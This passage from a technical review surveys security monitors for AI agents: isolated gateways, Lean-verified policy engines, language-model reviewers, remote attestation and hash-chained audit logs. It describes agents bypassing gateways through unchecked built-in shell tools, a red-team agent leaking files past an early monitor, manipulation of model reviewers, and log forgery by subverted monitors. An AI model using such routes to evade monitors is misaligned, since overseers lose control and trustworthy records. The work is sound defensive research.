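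Abdollahi and colleagues did not assess whether the agent's output was correct, so a run in which the agent gave up early would count as fast. The results also can't show whether Airlock caused any tasks to fail. The results are decent evidence that the design can run an ordinary agent at a tolerable speed, but weaker evidence about how useful the agent remains under a strict policy.

### An authorisation gateway on another host

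*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the decision to a separate computer, where the agent has no credentials and can't read or change the policy. Before running a tool, the agent's software sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway on that computer, which allows or refuses the call. By default, the gateway only decides, and the agent's own software carries out the action.

The gateway also identifies the user without relying on the agent. Each user signs their messages with a secret key, and each tool call must refer to the latest message the gateway has verified. Text in a web page that is presented as the owner's therefore carries no authority. This narrows the semantic gap a little, because the gateway gets some information directly from the user. However, it still can't determine whether a permitted action is what the user wanted, and an injected instruction can make the agent do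 anything the current user is permitted to do.

Kodathala tested a gateway with eight attack scenarios and 15 models, and it blocked every dangerous tool call. Among the models that completed the test, the number of scenarios a model refused on its own ranged from three to all eight. Kodathala points out that a gateway will obviously block a tool that its policy forbids, and that the result is valuable because it was consistent across models. The policy decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which is too short to plausibly include a trip across a network to another machine.

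These results also provide little evidence that the gateway's location improves security. In a banking test from AgentDojo, the gateway blocked all seven payments and other calls that served the attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. It relied on a list of approved recipients, and Kodathala says that any fixed policy with the same list would have blocked the same calls. He did not compare the gateway with a monitor inside the agent's process under the same conditions, so he did not measure how much security comes from placing the monitor outside that process.

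The most informative result is that the model bypassed the gateway without anyone breaking into the separate computer it ran on. Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without calling the gateway. Gemini CLI's file check failed in the same way.

Kodathala offers three remedies. A checking program can report an error if any built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. A stricter setup denies the agent access to the host's files and puts it on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest, in his view, is to keep all credentials on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

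Withholding credentials and removing file access protect different things. An agent without the upload credential can't log in to the company site, but it can still delete the build folder with its own shell. Removing access to the host's files would prevent the deletion, but a coding agent would then have no project to work on unless the gateway or another monitor supplied the files, as Airlock does. Kodathala makes whoever deploys the gateway responsible for closing the bypass, whereas Airlock closes it through the firmware's rules.

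The check can also run outside the host, without relying on the agent to ask for it, on a network processor, a card with its own processor that handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA says its BlueField cards can enforce network and file access policies at up to 800 gigabits per second. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a future version of Airlock could run its policies on such a card. The card would have to be the only route to the network and storage, and the user would have to trust its hardware, firmware and management software. It would also need the encryption keys to read the data passing through it, so some of the trust now placed in the monitor's machine would move to the card.

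### Attacks that isolation stops and trust that it moves

Isolation protects a monitor from direct tampering by the agent, such as edits to the monitor's policy or log. With Airlock, an agent that controlled its whole machine still could not edit the supervisor's policy or read the real credentials, provided that the monitor's machine, the processor and the firmware were not compromised. Confidential hardware extends this protection to attacks by the host.

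An isolated monitor still has to accept requests, and the agent can use those requests to attack it, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory. Isolation also doesn't stop a harmful request that the monitor correctly approves under a bad policy, or prevent the confused deputy problem.

Other attacks don't go through the agent. If a monitor installs a poisoned update, like the malicious versions of LiteLLM, the attacker's code runs inside the protected boundary from the start. A confidential virtual machine may make the attack harder to detect, because the hardware that blocks a hostile host from accessing the monitor's memory also blocks the host's security tools. Operator error can defeat an isolated monitor as easily as any other.

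How much isolation helps depends on where the risk comes from. In the earlier example, ten agents shared one monitor, the chance of subversion was 1%, and the expected loss was about 0.15 units. Suppose better isolation removes 90% of the risk that comes through the agents. If 0.8 percentage points of the 1% come through the agents, the total chance falls to 0.28% and the expected loss to about 0.08 units. If only 0.2 percentage points do, the chance falls to 0.82% and the expected loss to about 0.13 units. These numbers are illustrative, and no published data show which case is closer to reality.

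Airlock also gives each agent its own monitor, but the monitors all run the same software on the same type of processor, so a flaw in either could still expose every agent-monitor pair.

Strong isolation also makes a subverted monitor harder to detect. Airlock deliberately removes the independent sources of information that could expose false reports about the system's state, because each is also a possible escape route. The monitor's machine also serves the files that contain the agent's own software, so an attacker who controlled that machine could falsely report that the old build folder was gone and replace the program the agent would use to check.

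## Can a monitor be made small enough to prove correct?

Isolation leaves the code that handles the agent's requests exposed, and testing can't establish that this code handles every possible request correctly, so Anderson required a monitor small enough to analyze completely. The most thorough analysis is a machine-checked proof, and several recent designs for agent monitors come with one. These proofs mainly cover the part that makes decisions, but the much larger parts that observe the agent and carry out its actions usually have no proof.

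### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof shows that a piece of code, or a mathematical model of it, has a stated property if certain assumptions hold. People write the definitions, the property and the assumptions in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean 4, checks each step of the argument. Lean uses a small core program for the final check. The core rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it matters little whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

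In the running example, a designer might prove that the monitor never approves a deletion whose path lies outside the build directory. The proof would cover every path an agent could submit, whereas a test covers only the paths somebody tried. But if the proof treats a path only as text, a link inside the build directory could still redirect an approved deletion to a folder of photographs. The proof would be valid, but it would rest on the false assumption that a path written as inside the build directory always refers to something stored there.

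The designer can also prove the wrong property. In Hardy's story, for example, a proof that the permission check was correct would have succeeded, but the user could still have overwritten the billing records.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives an example in which whether a monitor is secure depends on the exact property being proved. A user approves the wording of an email reply, and the monitor lets the agent send one message per approval if it matches that wording. An attacker's email tells the agent to send some private data instead. Dongol asks whether the attack reveals anything that the attacker could not have learnt from the same agent if it ignored injected instructions. It reveals nothing more to an attacker who sees only the content and order of the messages, but it does to one who can also time them, because the reply arrives one step early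 if the private data happens to match the approved wording. Isabelle/HOL checked both results.

Dongol's theorems apply only to systems that meet seven assumptions. One is that a trusted program runs the agent's plan, so that the model cannot skip or change the steps. A monitor that refused every action would count as secure under this definition, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its work.

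### The seL4 kernel

The best-known precedent is seL4, a microkernel, meaning an operating-system kernel that does only the most basic jobs, such as separating programs and passing messages between them. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the kernel's C code always follows a formal specification of what the kernel should do. The proof rules out crashes in that code, including those caused by reading past the end of a list in memory, the fault behind the CrowdStrike outage.

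The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years, while the proof took about 20. Roughly 11 of those went into work specific to seL4, and the rest into methods and tools that other projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. It holds only if the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all work correctly. Researchers later compared the compiled program with the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler on the processors they covered.

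Judging roughly from these figures, a team might be able to prove correct the about 12,600 lines that Airlock adds, at great expense, but the Linux kernel on the monitor's machine is far larger.

A monitor could avoid Linux by running directly on seL4, with the agent's Linux system in a virtual machine beside it. But seL4 would only separate the two. The monitor would still need code to interpret the agent's requests, and that code would need its own proof and a specification of which requests are acceptable. Such a specification is harder to write than one for keeping programs apart.

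### How Tether checks a command

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands, developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two US universities. Such agents are hard to monitor because the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. A command that starts a Python script may read any file or contact any server. If the monitor runs the script to find out, the script may do damage before the monitor can decide whether to allow it.

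Tether handles this with a trial run:

1. It runs the command in a disposable file layer. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a temporary area. A local proxy, a program that relays network traffic, holds each outgoing request.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and Tether translates them into a short list of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
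3. The policy engine checks these actions in order and keeps track of which files contain sensitive data.
4. If the policy allows everything so far, Tether forwards the held request or, at the end of the command, applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

A file change stays reversible until the command ends, but Tether cannot recall a network request it has already forwarded, such as an upload, even if it refuses a later action in the same command.

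To keep track of sensitive data, Tether gives each file a label. The benchmark policy uses four levels of confidentiality, Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and a separate label for whether the data is trustworthy. When the agent copies a file, the copy takes on the label of the original. When a command prints a file's contents, the agent may remember them, so its working memory gets a label too. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the label of that memory and $\sigma(r)$ the label of file $r$, reading the file changes the memory's label to

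$$\mathcal{T}' = \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r),$$

where $\sqcup$ gives the lowest label at least as restrictive as both.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may upload a status report to GitHub but must not send out a company's inventory. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Action that Tether infers | Report's label before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Upload the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
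| 2. Copy the inventory into the report | Copy the inventory to the report | Public | Allow, and change the label to Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that evaluates each command separately has to treat them alike. Sistla and colleagues wrote an equivalent policy for OpenShell and found that it would allow all three. Dogwood, a policy engine from Amazon Web Services, can check a log of earlier actions and block the third command. But it needs a separate rule for each number of intermediate copies, so an agent could get past a two-copy rule by copying the inventory three times. Tether's labels allow one rule to cover any number of copies.

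This method is cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if it didn't. Under the benchmark policy, the label on the agent's memory also never becomes less restrictive, so an agent that has read a sensitive file can no longer send anything to an outside server, even unrelated text. Sistla and colleagues say they could add a way to lift such restrictions, but someone would then have to decide when it was safe to do so.

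### What Tether proves and what it trusts

The policy engine is written in Lean, and the proofs are about the same definitions that run as the program. Lean has checked proofs that a denied action leaves the engine's record of labels and permissions unchanged, and that a permissive rule cannot override another rule's denial. It has also checked that no policy can allow what a policy it depends on forbids, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. These properties hold for any policy written in Tether's language, so they still hold after a policy update.

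A second set of proofs covers the 24-rule policy used in the experiments. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write these proofs, which show that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can break any of seven security properties. One property keeps data labelled Secret on the local network. Another protects system files unless somebody has exempted them. Lean can confirm that the policy has these properties, but not that the labels and exemptions are sensible. If nobody labels the inventory as sensitive, the policy will let the agent upload it.

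All these proofs concern abstract actions, and Tether relies on unproved software to determine what those actions were. Its trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the tracing program, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the code that translates system calls into actions, and Lean's core, compiler and runtime. If the translation misses a copy, the policy engine will correctly apply the policy to an incomplete account of what happened.

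Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating chains of file operations with known correct labels, running them through randomly chosen commands, and comparing the results. They also told an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to bypass the monitor by leaking sensitive files or changing protected ones. The agent's success rate was 40% against an early version and fell to 0% by the third. The two methods exposed bugs in the unproved part, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names.

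This is an example of how a monitor with a proved policy engine can fail. The 0% result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from ten tasks in a simple artificial environment, and a second language model discarded any action it judged to be beyond what Tether can model.

Sistla and colleagues exclude other threats by assuming that the attacker cannot alter the monitor or exploit the Linux kernel, although the agent's commands run on that kernel. The proofs cannot show that the monitor running on a particular machine is the version Lean checked. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated servers used in the tests, so a real deployment would need more trusted code to inspect such traffic.

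### Test results and what "in scope" excludes

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks that pair ordinary software work with hidden harmful tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest supplied 199 adversarial and 218 benign runs, and LinuxArena supplied 145 adversarial and 1,372 benign runs. Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs. It also wrongly blocked 2.3% of the benign runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% of those from LinuxArena, or 74 of 1,590 in total.

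Most of these false positives are defensible because a careful user might want to know about them. In 50 cases, the agent edited a protected system file without being asked to, and in 7 it contacted a server that the task didn't mention. The other 17 came mainly from commands such as whole-disk searches, which open secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. These make up about 1% of the benign runs.

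Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. At its overall false-positive rate of 4.7%, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones.

The perfect score covers only "in-scope" runs, in which every action happens in the foreground and is of a kind Tether can trace and model. Before applying that test, Sistla and colleagues dropped runs that needed outside services they could not simulate and runs they could not replay to the end. Among the remaining runs, they excluded three kinds from the main results:

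- In some, the agent started background processes, which the tracing program stops following once the main command ends.
- Others used databases, where Tether can detect a connection but cannot follow the data inside.
- The third kind were "semantic" attacks, such as malicious changes to code that the agent was allowed to edit.

The paper estimates that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require judgement about content, which no formal monitor can supply. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. The number of runs excluded from the main test is unknown, because the paper gives no run counts and does not make clear whether these are percentages of all replayable runs or only of the excluded ones. If they are percentages of all replayable runs, the main test covered only about 36% of those runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and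 6% on LinuxArena.

Sistla and colleagues show that a stricter policy could intercept the runs with background processes and databases by blocking those operations or asking the user. They don't report a false-positive rate for that policy, and it could be high because developers often start a web server in the background to test their work.

Tether may also do worse on tasks that weren't used to refine its policy. Sistla and colleagues set each task's labels without using information about the harmful tasks, but they refined the shared policy by running it on benchmark recordings and improving rules that performed badly. Even if the 344 attacks were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers will look for actions that the monitor misses rather than choose at random.

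### Two other designs with proofs

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a more general result about a simpler model. It considers agents that look for security flaws in a client's systems, work in which the same action can be legitimate on one server and a crime on another. A contract specifies which targets the agent may reach, which actions it may take, how much of each resource it may use and where it may send its findings. For example, it might allow up to 10,000 read requests to one company's websites. If one of those sites redirects the agent to another company's site, the monitor blocks the next request.

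Let $P$ be any finite sequence of actions that an agent proposes, and let $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ be the actions that a monitor enforcing contract $C$ lets through. The main theorem is

$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P) \models C,$$

which means that the actions let through always satisfy the contract. The proof goes one action at a time. The empty sequence satisfies the contract, a blocked action changes nothing, and the monitor lets an action through only if the contract still holds afterwards. The agent can be hostile, because the argument never uses the reasons behind its proposals.

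The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the monitor, so most of the security depends on the assumption that the monitor receives a correct description of every relevant action before it takes effect. Gemini CLI would have failed this condition because its shell tool was unchecked. David and colleagues state the assumption openly and leave whoever deploys the system to ensure that it holds. They present a formal model and do not evaluate a working monitor.

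They also identify limits that better engineering would not remove. No procedure can determine in advance, for every tool, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action, so the monitor has to check actions as they happen. The monitor also can't stop an agent from hiding secrets in an allowed message, because the model includes the message's destination and size but not its text.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete program for running agents, developed at Amazon. The program is written in Lean, so many of the paper's theorems concern checks in the code that runs. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission the agent has, and functions that touch files, the network or other programs require the matching token. The tokens are a version of Hardy's capabilities. An injected instruction can change what the model requests, but it can't create a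 token.

Eisenach and colleagues prove, among other things, that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it. Stating such properties precisely can expose mistakes, such as the natural but false assumption that every agent further down the chain stays within the permissions recorded for the first one. Later agents can exceed those permissions because each agent also passes on access to its own branches of the code repository. The researchers' theorem accounts for this.

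The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What Lean checks | What it leaves to trust or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Properties of the policy engine and seven properties of one policy | Linux kernel, tracing, file layer, proxy, translation into actions, Lean |
| Alignment Contracts, by David and colleagues | A model monitor lets through only what the contract allows | The real monitor's code, complete and correct observation of actions, the contract, Lean |
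| L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues | Individual checks on file paths, permissions, budgets and review | Linux kernel, six C files, programs such as Git, the model provider's interface, Lean |

L3M's theorems are closer to a working system than those for Alignment Contracts, but each covers less. The proof that a file tool cannot leave the agent's folders covers the text of the path, while ordinary code checks for links at run time. The rule that no other part of the program can create tokens depends on an unproven check during the build. Eisenach and colleagues say that they have no safety theorem for a whole session and that they argue, but do not prove, that the individual checks work together as intended.

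None of the three provides a complete monitor with a proof comparable to seL4's. The decision-making part is small enough to prove correct, but in Tether and L3M it depends on Linux to separate programs and report what they do. Moving the monitor to a smaller kernel would help with separation, though Tether would still need information from the system that runs the agent's commands.

### Language models as monitors

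A language model can read a command, the conversation and a description of the task, then judge whether the action seems acceptable, so nobody has to write formal rules. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such a model has no "precise contract", an exact specification of which actions it should allow after which events. Without one, nobody can prove that the model enforces the intended policy. The paper also warns that an attacker can write text that manipulates the monitor, and cites research that developed attacks against a model and its guard separately, then combined them to defeat both.

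Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They ran Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's policy included in full.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Benign runs blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
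| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Giving the model the written policy reduced false alarms, but it also reduced the share of attacks blocked across both benchmarks from 91.6% to 89.2%. The model sometimes allowed requests to servers outside the approved list. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command that started the script looked harmless. The model could also reach a different verdict when it reviewed the same run again.

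The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs that Tether can model, and because Tether's policy had already been refined on these benchmarks. Even so, Auto Mode with the policy produced fewer false alarms than Tether on LinuxArena and missed only two of 145 attacks. These results support using formal rules for questions such as whether sensitive data is about to leave the machine. They provide little evidence about semantic attacks, which the test excluded and where a language model might have an advantage.

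Formal rules have trouble with such attacks because they cannot capture purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and that formal policy languages cannot express them. David and colleagues note that their monitor cannot distinguish a well-meaning agent from a hostile one if both take the same observable actions. A change to the code that checks passwords may fix a bug or let an attacker in, and a rule about which files the agent may edit would allow both changes or block both.

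One proposed compromise has a language model translate the user's request into a formal policy, which ordinary software then enforces. People can then inspect a fixed set of rules before the agent starts. But somebody still has to check the translation, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that ambiguity in the original request makes a fully reliable automatic check impossible. A mistranslated rule could also be worse than a single bad judgement, because the monitor would apply it every time.

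L3M uses a language model as a second check inside limits set by the tokens. By default, a separate reviewer model examines each call that the system cannot undo and no token confines. The agent and the reviewer may exchange arguments, and if they still disagree, a person decides. Eisenach and colleagues prove that such a call runs only after the reviewer has judged it safe or a person has approved it. They do not prove that the reviewer's judgement is correct, and they describe review as "defence in depth, not a boundary". An attacker who misleads the reviewer can get the call approved without a person seeing it.

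Requiring approval from both the formal rules and a language model is safer than relying on the model alone, because a manipulated model can fail to block a harmful action but cannot allow one that the rules forbid. The protection depends on how much the rules permit. They might prevent a coding agent from uploading the inventory, but they have to let it edit the project's code, so only the model could block a malicious edit.

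## How can outsiders check which monitor is running and what it has done?

An agent that reaches everything through its monitor can't tell an intact monitor from a subverted one that gives the same answers. People and services outside the monitor's control have a better chance of telling them apart. The developer can check from a phone, the company site that receives the report can require proof before accepting it, and an auditor can compare the monitor's log with a copy held elsewhere. These checks work only if the evidence depends on something the monitor can't produce itself, such as a signature made with someone else's key.

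### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation gives a distant party a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine loaded. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the body that sets internet standards, describes the method in general terms. One party, the verifier, checks the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. Suppose the company site plays both roles and wants to accept uploads only from a monitor whose code it knows. The check has four steps:

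1. **Measurement at load.** When the monitor's machine starts, protected hardware or firmware computes a hash of the software it loads. On Arm's confidential virtual machines, this covers the machine's initial state, including its kernel and start-up settings.
2. **Fresh challenge.** The site sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. **Signed report.** The hardware or firmware puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key that the monitor's software can't read.
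4. **Comparison with expected values.** The site checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the hash of an approved build.

If an attacker starts a modified monitor, its hash will differ from the approved one. The attacker can't forge a report with the approved hash without the signing key, and can't reuse an old report because it would contain the wrong nonce.

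IETF points out that the nonce shows when the hardware signed the report, but the values inside may be much older. For example, a machine that started in January can sign a report in March that contains January's measurement. Timestamps have the same limit and also need a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. IETF also describes a scheme that sends the same number to many machines at intervals, but an attacker who delays those numbers can make old evidence pass as fresh.

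The report also has to come from the right machine. Otherwise, an attacker could run a subverted monitor on one machine and forward the site's challenge to an honest monitor on another. To prevent this, the report can include the fingerprint of a key that only the attested machine holds, and the site can require that key for the upload.

Some checks that designers call attestation do not provide this protection. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an "attestation plane" that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. The monitor makes this comparison inside its own process. It produces no signed report, and nothing measures the monitor's program or host. The check can catch a swapped tool while the monitor is sound, but a compromised monitor could report that everything matched. The paper acknowledges that this differs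 from remote attestation and explains that a signature would add nothing, because no separate party produces the measurement.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

A matching measurement identifies the program that started, but that program may still have flaws. Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited, would probably have passed attestation, because the flaws were in software that OpenAI had chosen to run. Attestation would have blocked the poisoned versions of LiteLLM at a site that expected the hash of an earlier version, but not at a site that automatically approved each new release.

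An attacker can also exploit a flaw to take over the monitor after it starts. If the attack changes only what is in memory, the measurement made at load stays the same, and the subverted monitor can answer every new challenge with a genuine report. Abdollahi and colleagues state this limit for Airlock, their design that runs the agent and monitor in separate confidential virtual machines. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, describes attestation as proof that specific, unmodified code is running in an uncompromised environment, which is too strong for a report that relies on measurements made at load. Restarting the monitor from an approved copy would remove an attack that existed only in memory, but the attacker could exploit the same flaw again.

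The policy needs its own measurement because an attacker can loosen the rules without changing the hash of the monitor's program. A site that checks only the program could accept a sound monitor with a bad policy. Airlock's report includes the policy that controls how its two machines communicate, and its log records a hash of each file and network policy.

The verifier is also trusted software, and it has to read data that an attacker may have written. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that each type of protected hardware has its own evidence format, so supporting a new type usually means adding code to the verifier. A bug in the code for one type can compromise the checks for all of them. Its design moves this code into small programs that the verifier downloads and runs in a sandbox, and the signed result identifies which program did the checking. This added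 less than 3 milliseconds for AMD's confidential machines when the cryptography ran outside the sandbox. A faulty program should affect only its own type of hardware, but somebody still has to decide which programs to approve.

The IETF suggests that a relying party could ask the verifier for attestation too. This is useful if the verifier runs on somebody else's machine, but it adds another set of expected values and another manufacturer's certificate to trust.

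### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to agents that other people run. A guardrail here is a check on an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers. The developer of an online agent may claim to use one, but the user can't see whether it runs, and the developer may not want to publish the rest of the agent. The paper's system lets the developer prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the agent private.

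The developer puts a public program, which contains the guardrail, into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures this program, and the private agent loads afterwards. A small server in the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, so the guardrail can check what passes through. For a question $x$ and an answer $r$, the enclave signs the program's measurement together with

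$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x,r).$$

The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with that of the public program, and recomputes $d$ from the question and answer. If all three checks pass, the answer came from the program with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues tested this by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed in all 210 trials.

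The tests used the agent program OpenClaw and two guardrails, one for harmful content and one for factual errors. Guardrail checks and response generation took 25–38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary cloud machine, though times varied widely between requests. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much, about 19 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent.

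The proof shows that the guardrail ran but gives little evidence that the answer is safe. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content guardrail detected only 54% of unsafe material, so a user could receive a valid proof with a harmful answer. The guardrail also has to be public, which lets a dishonest developer search for text that gets past it. The private agent runs inside the same enclave as the guardrail, so if a flaw lets the agent run commands there, it may be able to bypass the check without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts that cannot execute, but this would rule out many useful agents.

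Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. That may be reasonable for a developer who already uses Amazon's cloud, but it means one company could vouch for a false measurement.

In the version for chat services, the signed data include the answer but not the question. A dishonest developer could therefore save a guarded answer such as "Yes, that is a sensible plan", along with its proof, and present both in reply to a different question. The signature, measurement and hash of the answer would all be valid. Signing the question as well would prevent this, and a user could add a random number to stop the developer from reusing an answer to the same question.

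### Hash chains and copies elsewhere

Attestation concerns the program, so an outsider who wants to know what the monitor did needs a log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry depends on the one before it. Let $r_i$ be the record of action $i$, let $H$ be a cryptographic hash function, and let $h_0$ be a fixed starting value. The log stores each record with

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

Suppose an attacker uses the monitor to upload a customer list, and the log records this correctly. The attacker later changes that record to hide the upload. The short hashes below are made up for illustration.

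| Record | Original hash | Recomputed hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$: deleted the old build folder | $h_1$ = 4c | 4c |
| $r_2$: uploaded the customer list, later changed to "uploaded the report" | $h_2$ = b7 | 19 |
| $r_3$: uploaded the weekly summary | $h_3$ = e2 | 83 |

If the attacker changes only the text of $r_2$, an auditor who recomputes its hash will get 19 instead of the stored b7. Replacing b7 with 19 moves the mismatch to the next entry, because $h_3$ depends on $h_2$. But an attacker who holds the whole log can replace both hashes and produce a chain with no mismatches. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the log's $h_3$ with the original value, e2, saved where the attacker cannot change it. That one value is enough to detect a change in any of the three records.

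Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these attacks on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited and deleted records at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final record, because no record follows it. The 90% detection rate reflects their choice of positions, since a randomly chosen record would almost never be the last.

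They also grouped records into batches and computed one hash for each batch, using a structure called a Merkle tree that lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. This caught changes to the final record too. However, an attacker who recomputes all the hashes can create a second consistent history, and neither the chain nor the batches detected any of the ten false histories tested. Comparing them with batch hashes stored on a public blockchain exposed all ten.

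An outside copy, often called an anchor, can be kept with a timestamping service, in a public append-only log, or on an auditor's own computer, so a blockchain isn't required. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the same operator may make changes evident but still requires trust in that operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly when the parties in a dispute never agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal audits, they think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough.

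Saving anchors more often leaves fewer recent records exposed. At one action per second, anchoring in batches of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of records unanchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 actions this way would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. Batches of 10 would cut the exposed period to 10 seconds and raise the cost to about $23. These estimates depend on changing transaction fees, but cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

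More seriously, the chain cannot include an action that nobody recorded. If the monitor omits a deletion before computing the hashes, the remaining records will still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. An outside hash also cannot restore lost records, so somebody must keep a copy of the records as well.

### Airlock's agent ledger

Airlock combines attestation with an outside log. Abdollahi and colleagues' agent ledger, a program on the monitor's machine, records every policy the monitor loads, the monitor's decisions on file requests, the network connections the agent opens and those that leave the monitor's machine. It records each file creation, renaming and deletion separately but combines the reads and writes for each open file to save space.

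The ledger normally collects records for two seconds, chains them and sends them to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only Microsoft service. Each entry there contains a hash for the group and as many of the records as fit within 8 kilobytes. If an attacker later deletes the local log, an auditor can still recover those records and count the others that are missing.

Each ledger entry should also show which software wrote it. The ledger's first record is therefore the monitor's attestation report, which includes fingerprints of the ledger's signing key and of the current boot, and every later entry identifies the same boot. An attacker cannot pass off a forged ledger by starting it with a genuine report, because the forged entries would be signed with a different key or identify a different boot. A booking site could then check that a request came from an agent running under a known monitor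 and policy.

Airlock sends some log entries to the outside service before the action happens and others afterward. In the running example, the log entry for the upload's connection must reach the service before the monitor opens that connection, because nobody can recall data after it leaves the machine. The deletion of the build folder goes ahead immediately, and its record follows within a few seconds. Unencrypted web requests and lookups of internet addresses don't wait either. An attacker who takes over the monitor's machine may therefore be able to erase the last few seconds of those records, but not the record of an encrypted connection that had already opened.

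The delay applies only to new connections, so if the agent sends several files over one connection, the later files presumably don't wait. The record also identifies the destination but not the content, so an upload of the customer list to the company site would look much like an upload of the report.

Waiting for the outside service added an average of 259 milliseconds per connection. Tasks opened 14.6 such connections on average, mostly to the language model, so the waits added about 3.8 seconds per task. Recording file requests added less than a tenth of a second per task. Mean task time rose 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. That is about 11% longer than the 85.7 seconds the same tasks took without Airlock. The emulated test hardware should affect the wait for a distant service less than it affects Airlock's other delays.

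The ledger sends a record every ten seconds even when the agent is idle, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped sending. This exposes an attacker who blocks all the records, but a subverted monitor could keep sending them and leave out only the theft. An attacker who has taken over the monitor also controls the program that holds connections until the log entry arrives, and could open a connection without a record.

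The auditor also has to trust Microsoft's service to keep old entries and show everyone the current version. This requires less trust than relying on the monitor's own log, because an attacker would have to compromise two separately run systems to rewrite an entry that had already reached the service.

### Signed reports of behaviour

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose frequent reports on how agents behave on supercomputers shared by many researchers. In their system, AEGIS, a collector on each computer records selected system calls. By default, it sends a signed bundle every second with the agent's file and network activity, the amount of data the agent has moved and a hash of its process state. A central verifier checks each bundle against the rules for the agent's task. The verifier also sends random challenges so that the collector can't delay its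 reports unnoticed, and records its own decisions in a hash-chained log.

This can reveal changes in behaviour that a measurement made at load would miss. In tests of four attacks, with three trials each, AEGIS detected every attack about half a second after it began. It then has the job scheduler slow, suspend or stop the agent, but by then the agent has already acted. In the median trial, between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before detection, depending on the attack, and a password or access token could easily fit in that. Airlock's check is safer for actions such as uploads because it happens before the connection opens.

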